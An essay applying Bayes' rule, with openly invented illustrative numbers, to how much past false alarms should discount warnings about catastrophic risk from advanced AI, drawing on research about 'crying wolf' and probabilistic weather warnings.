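Bayes' rule shows how much a record of false alarms should matter. Under the rule, the probability of a danger after an alarm depends on how likely the danger was before, how often people raise the alarm when a danger is real, and how often they raise it when there is none.

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Imagine 1,000 new technologies, of which 100, or 10 per cent, are seriously dangerous. People raise the alarm about 90 per cent of the dangerous ones, which makes 90 true alarms. If they also raise it about 30 per cent of the 900 safe ones, there are 270 false alarms. Of the 360 alarms, 90 are true, so the chance that a technology is dangerous rises from 10 per cent to 25 per cent once somebody raises the alarm:

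0.10 × 0.90 / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.25

If people raise the alarm about 80 per cent of the safe technologies, there are 720 false alarms and still only 90 true ones. The chance of danger after an alarm is 90 in 810, or about 11 per cent. The alarm is almost no evidence of danger, because people would probably have raised it even if the technology were safe.

The sceptics are right that if experts warn about nearly every new machine, their warning about this one is poor evidence of danger. But the chance of danger is still about 11 per cent, close to where it started. A long record of false alarms is a reason to ignore the alarm and examine the machine, though it doesn't show that the machine is safe. If a test then finds behaviour that is three times as likely in a dangerous technology as in a safe one, the chance of danger rises from 11 to about 27 per cent, however many past warnings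 were wrong. The argument behind a warning has to be checked in the same way, by asking whether its premises are true of the machine in question.

No thinking machine has caused a catastrophe in over 75 years, so a sceptic might argue that the starting figure of 10 per cent is too high. That record justifies a low figure for machines like those of the past. It is much weaker evidence about far more capable machines, because ELIZA and Shakey were not capable of causing a catastrophe.

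Nobody knows the rate of false alarms either. In an earlier post, Astral Codex Ten complained that people who list failed scares never count the times people worried too little, as they did about tobacco and leaded petrol. algon33, in *The doomers were right*, notes that Yann LeCun has compared fears about AI with old fears about coffee. Coffee is doubtful as a false alarm, because kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Astral Codex Ten points out that people did organise revolutions in them.

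Fear of being wrong also affects which warnings the public hears. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, found in ten studies with 5,342 participants that people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but very large risks because they expected others to blame them if nothing happened. If experts stay silent for this reason, the public will hear fewer false alarms but also fewer correct warnings.

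Including a probability in a warning may help. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports research in which people were more likely to trust and follow bad-weather warnings that gave a probability. A probability also makes it possible to score a warner fairly, and worldspiritsockpuppet's *How much should the ideal person* recommends doing this instead of denouncing every danger that fails to appear. Someone who gives 20 separate warnings, each of a 10 per cent risk, should expect about two to come true. There is a 12 per cent chance that none will, so 20 false alarms in a row would be only weak evidence that the warner exaggerates. The chance of 50 in a row is about half a per cent, so after that many it would be reasonable to stop believing the 10 per cent figure.
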